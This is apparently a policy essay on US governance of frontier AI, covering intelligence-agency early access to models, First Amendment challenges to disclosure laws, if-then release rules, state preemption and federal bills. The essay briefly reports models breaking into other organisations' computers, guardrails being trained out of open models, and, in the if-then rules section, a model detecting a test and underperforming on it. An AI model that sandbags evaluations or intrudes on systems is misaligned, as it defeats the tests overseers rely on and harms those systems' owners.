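In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about a gradual transfer of power to intelligence agencies than about a single dramatic abuse. Under the June executive order, the NSA decides which models the government should review, and officials can see those models before almost anyone else. Leicht expects these officials to discover that they can influence a release without banning anything, for example by evaluating slowly or returning a company's call on Monday instead of Friday.

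Companies would go along because they feared something worse. Critics would soften the harshest restrictions but not eliminate them. Once the findings were classified, the agencies could claim that only they knew enough to make policy.

This is a prediction, and Leicht accepts that the security risks are real. Some events already fit it. The government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its Mythos model through the Project Glasswing programme, and told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The review framework is still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. But the civilian testing centre recovered after seeming close to collapse, which Leicht takes as evidence that competent civilians can regain a role.

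Giving the information to an intelligence service carries a further danger. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks as part of its job. If a developer gives it a working attack on widely used software, the agency has a reason to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, leaving hospitals and utilities that use the software exposed. A law on early access should therefore set a deadline for passing such findings to the people who can fix the software.

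### Is forced disclosure compelled speech?

A developer could also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, and two 2024 decisions would support the challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement to assess and report the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. Those reports would have gone to the state in confidence, so keeping AI reports confidential may not protect a reporting law from a challenge. A developer could similarly argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea and that California is forcing it to describe its product in the state's terms.

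California's best answer is that both of those laws made companies give opinions about other people's speech, while a frontier developer reports on its own product. Courts have been more lenient with requirements to disclose plain facts about a product or service, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The distinction is less clear for language models. Their output is text, so a developer might argue that a rule about dangerous text is a rule about speech.

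A law that requires companies to report facts, such as the date of a training run, a test score or the theft of a model's weights, is probably the easiest to defend in an American court. A duty to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, as in Europe, calls for an opinion and would be harder to defend. If judges applied their strictest test, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that every paragraph it required from the company helped to prevent them.

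Even if the developer won completely, the government could still get information through whistleblower protection and voluntary government testing, because neither forces a company to write anything.

### How much harm could each power do?

The table compares ways an honest government and a vindictive one might use the same powers. The limits in the last column are suggestions.

| Power | Honest use | Abuse | Possible limit |
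|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Spot a danger early | Leak an embarrassing report about a company that criticised the president | Record everyone who opens a report, and prosecute leaks |
| Early access to models | Warn the owners of vulnerable systems | Stall a launch, or keep software flaws for spying | A deadline, written reasons and a duty to warn defenders |
| Employees' tips | Find a test result that managers hid | Use weak complaints to harass one company | Independent checks before any restriction |
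| Export controls | Keep a dangerous model from a hostile state | Take a model off the market to win an argument | Quick review by a court |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a compromised supplier out of weapons systems | Punish a company for its contract terms | Evidence of a real security threat |

Winter and Bullock are mostly right that information powers are less open to abuse than emergency powers. A leak or a frivolous investigation could hurt a company badly, but losing its customers overnight would usually hurt it more. Early access is the main exception, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may agree to almost anything to get a delayed product released.

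To prevent abuse, Winter and Bullock rely mainly on oversight by elected officials, which in the US means Congress and the White House. But White House oversight won't help if the abuse begins there. Congress is a better check, particularly from January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses and can challenge the administration through investigations and spending negotiations (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Legislators will also need help to understand what they find. Asterisk suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advisers from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995.

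Congress could also limit how officials use reports, for instance by banning their use in contract disputes. This rule would be hard to enforce by itself because officials rarely admit to a bad motive. A stronger version would require officials who restrict a model to say which information they relied on and show it to a judge. They could publish a summary of their reasons by default and ask for secrecy only where it protects someone from attack. If the government had followed such a rule in June, outsiders would know more about whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown.

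Leicht would go further and spread the power itself among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. Companies might be more candid with a body like that, but it would have to persuade somebody else to act on its findings, which takes time.

### When learning becomes a reason to wait

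People who want binding limits now could accept everything above and still say that it misses the larger danger, which is delay. A legislator who doesn't want to confront the AI companies can always ask for another study. Each report will raise new questions, so the evidence will never be complete. Meanwhile, some of the options that the information was supposed to preserve will disappear.

The risk of delay is clearest with open models. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January, and a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model in October. A government that wants to keep the ability away from criminals has nine months to act, however much it still has to learn. After October, anyone can copy the weights. The classifiers that satisfied officials about Anthropic's Fable 5 would not help either, because users can train such guardrails out of an open model,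 as Leicht notes.

Automated research could shorten the time further. If Congress takes 18 months to pass a law and companies produce a new generation of models every six months, the law will arrive three generations after the evidence for it. If automation cuts the interval between generations to two months, the law will arrive nine generations late.

Congress's record in 2026 gives critics a good argument. Legislators clearly had enough information to know something was wrong, because the public had known since July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. Yet in late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

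After the Hugging Face break-in, the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam began pushing to add rules on containing models to a pending bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Public reports can therefore lead to stronger proposals, but they can't make a legislature vote on them.

Winter and Bullock admit that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't say how a government would know when that point had arrived. Some of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who spoke to reporters in November would probably say it already has.

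### The case for binding limits now

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what such limits could look like. The government already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories into biosafety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Under the proposal, it would do the same for AI, and federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid a known risk would face real consequences.

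The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect because an inspector can weigh plutonium, while two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Six months is a short time to resolve such a disagreement, and the examiners would have to come from the same small pool of experts that everyone else recruits from. But relying on reports alone also has a weakness, because without an agreed scale, officials who receive a worrying test result have no standard way to decide what they must do about it.

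Winter and Bullock reply to these critics that information rules can pass now and don't stop anyone from campaigning for stricter ones. California's experience is consistent with this. After its governor vetoed SB 1047, the state passed the milder SB 53, and it is now planning its next steps on mandatory safety standards.

One state isn't much evidence, and a weak law could still reduce the pressure for a strong one. This risk is greatest when the weak law prohibits other governments from passing stronger ones.

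### If-then rules

Legislators can also decide in advance when they will stop waiting. Winter and Bullock describe an if-then rule as one that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Legislators would vote on it before they knew which company it would affect. This invented example concerns attacks on water systems.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every new model that a large developer plans to release or use widely in-house |
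| Test | 40 separate attempts to take over a copy of a water utility's control system without human help |
| Tester | The federal testing centre, or an outside laboratory it has certified |
| Trigger | At least 12 successes |
| Immediate action | A 90-day ban on public release, while utilities receive repair instructions |
| Early exit | Permission to offer the model as a closed service if independent testers fail to defeat its safeguards |
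| Open weights | No publication until the utilities have made the repairs |
| Review | An appeal to a judge within ten days, and a yearly vote on whether to change the trigger |

The number of attempts matters because models don't perform the same way every time. Suppose testers make ten attempts and three successes trigger the rule. A fairly weak model that succeeds 10% of the time would trigger it by luck in about 7% of cases, and a dangerous model that succeeds half the time would fail to trigger it in about 5%. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 12 successes, both errors fall below 1%. A model that succeeds about 30% of the time could still land on either side of the threshold, so the developer and the government would probably argue most about models like this.

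A rule like this would partly address the fear of overreach. It would apply equally to companies whether or not the president likes them, and developers would know the consequences of a bad result beforehand. But it would restrain officials only if Congress also limited their use of other powers against the same model for the same reason.

The rule could fail in other ways. A developer might train a model to do badly on the test, or the model might detect the test and underperform. The trigger covers only a danger that legislators foresaw, and California's list of critical incidents has already missed most of the year's best-known cases. Legislators could add a general backstop that applies if the testing centre reports a serious danger of any kind and officials make no decision within 30 days. The developer would then have to keep the model from spreading further until officials decide.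 They could still allow the release, but they would have to do so openly instead of letting the deadline pass.

### Can states act if Congress doesn't?

Congress can preempt state laws, which means preventing states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done this for most state AI laws, though its final version would have lasted only five years, exempted some laws, and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money.

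Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually replace many state ones, since the same models are used nationwide. They object to removing state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. They write that with earlier new technologies, Congress preempted state rules only after settling on its own approach, even when that approach was deregulation. A broad ban on state rules would also be hard to undo, because Congress passes so few laws. A state law that turns out badly affects one state's rules, and Congress can still override it.

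Supporters of preemption reasonably worry that companies could have to follow 50 different sets of rules. For frontier safety, that problem is still mostly hypothetical, because the state laws so far are very similar.

OpenAI proposes preempting state laws only once a federal framework is in place, which is much safer than the moratorium. But a federal agency could later stop collecting reports or enforcing the rules, and the states could do nothing about it. Congress could prevent this by making the preemption lapse whenever the federal system stops operating.

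### Federal bills after the midterms

The main federal proposals already involve some version of this trade. A draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit keeps some options open, since states would get their powers back without a new vote in Congress. But a ban that began in 2027 would run until 2030, and AI could change a great deal before then.

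In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. The bill would require large developers to write risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set national standards so that rules don't vary from state to state. On November 19, three House members from both parties released an outline for another AI safety bill, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

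Writing before the elections, Leicht wanted Congress to pass something like the FRONTIER Act quickly, even if that made the law somewhat worse. A legislature that waits for a crisis may give the executive too much power, as Leicht thinks Congress did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. This argument should appeal to people on both sides, because a modest law passed before a crisis could restrain officials as well as companies.

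The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for a stronger law. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan's claim about voters may be too generous. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but still thinks strong legislation has become much more likely.

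Democrats can't pass a federal law alone. Hashim's count on the morning after the election gave them up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join a united Democratic party. Any federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support, and Republicans may ask for preemption in return. Before accepting, Democrats should check that the states would lose only the powers that the new law replaces.
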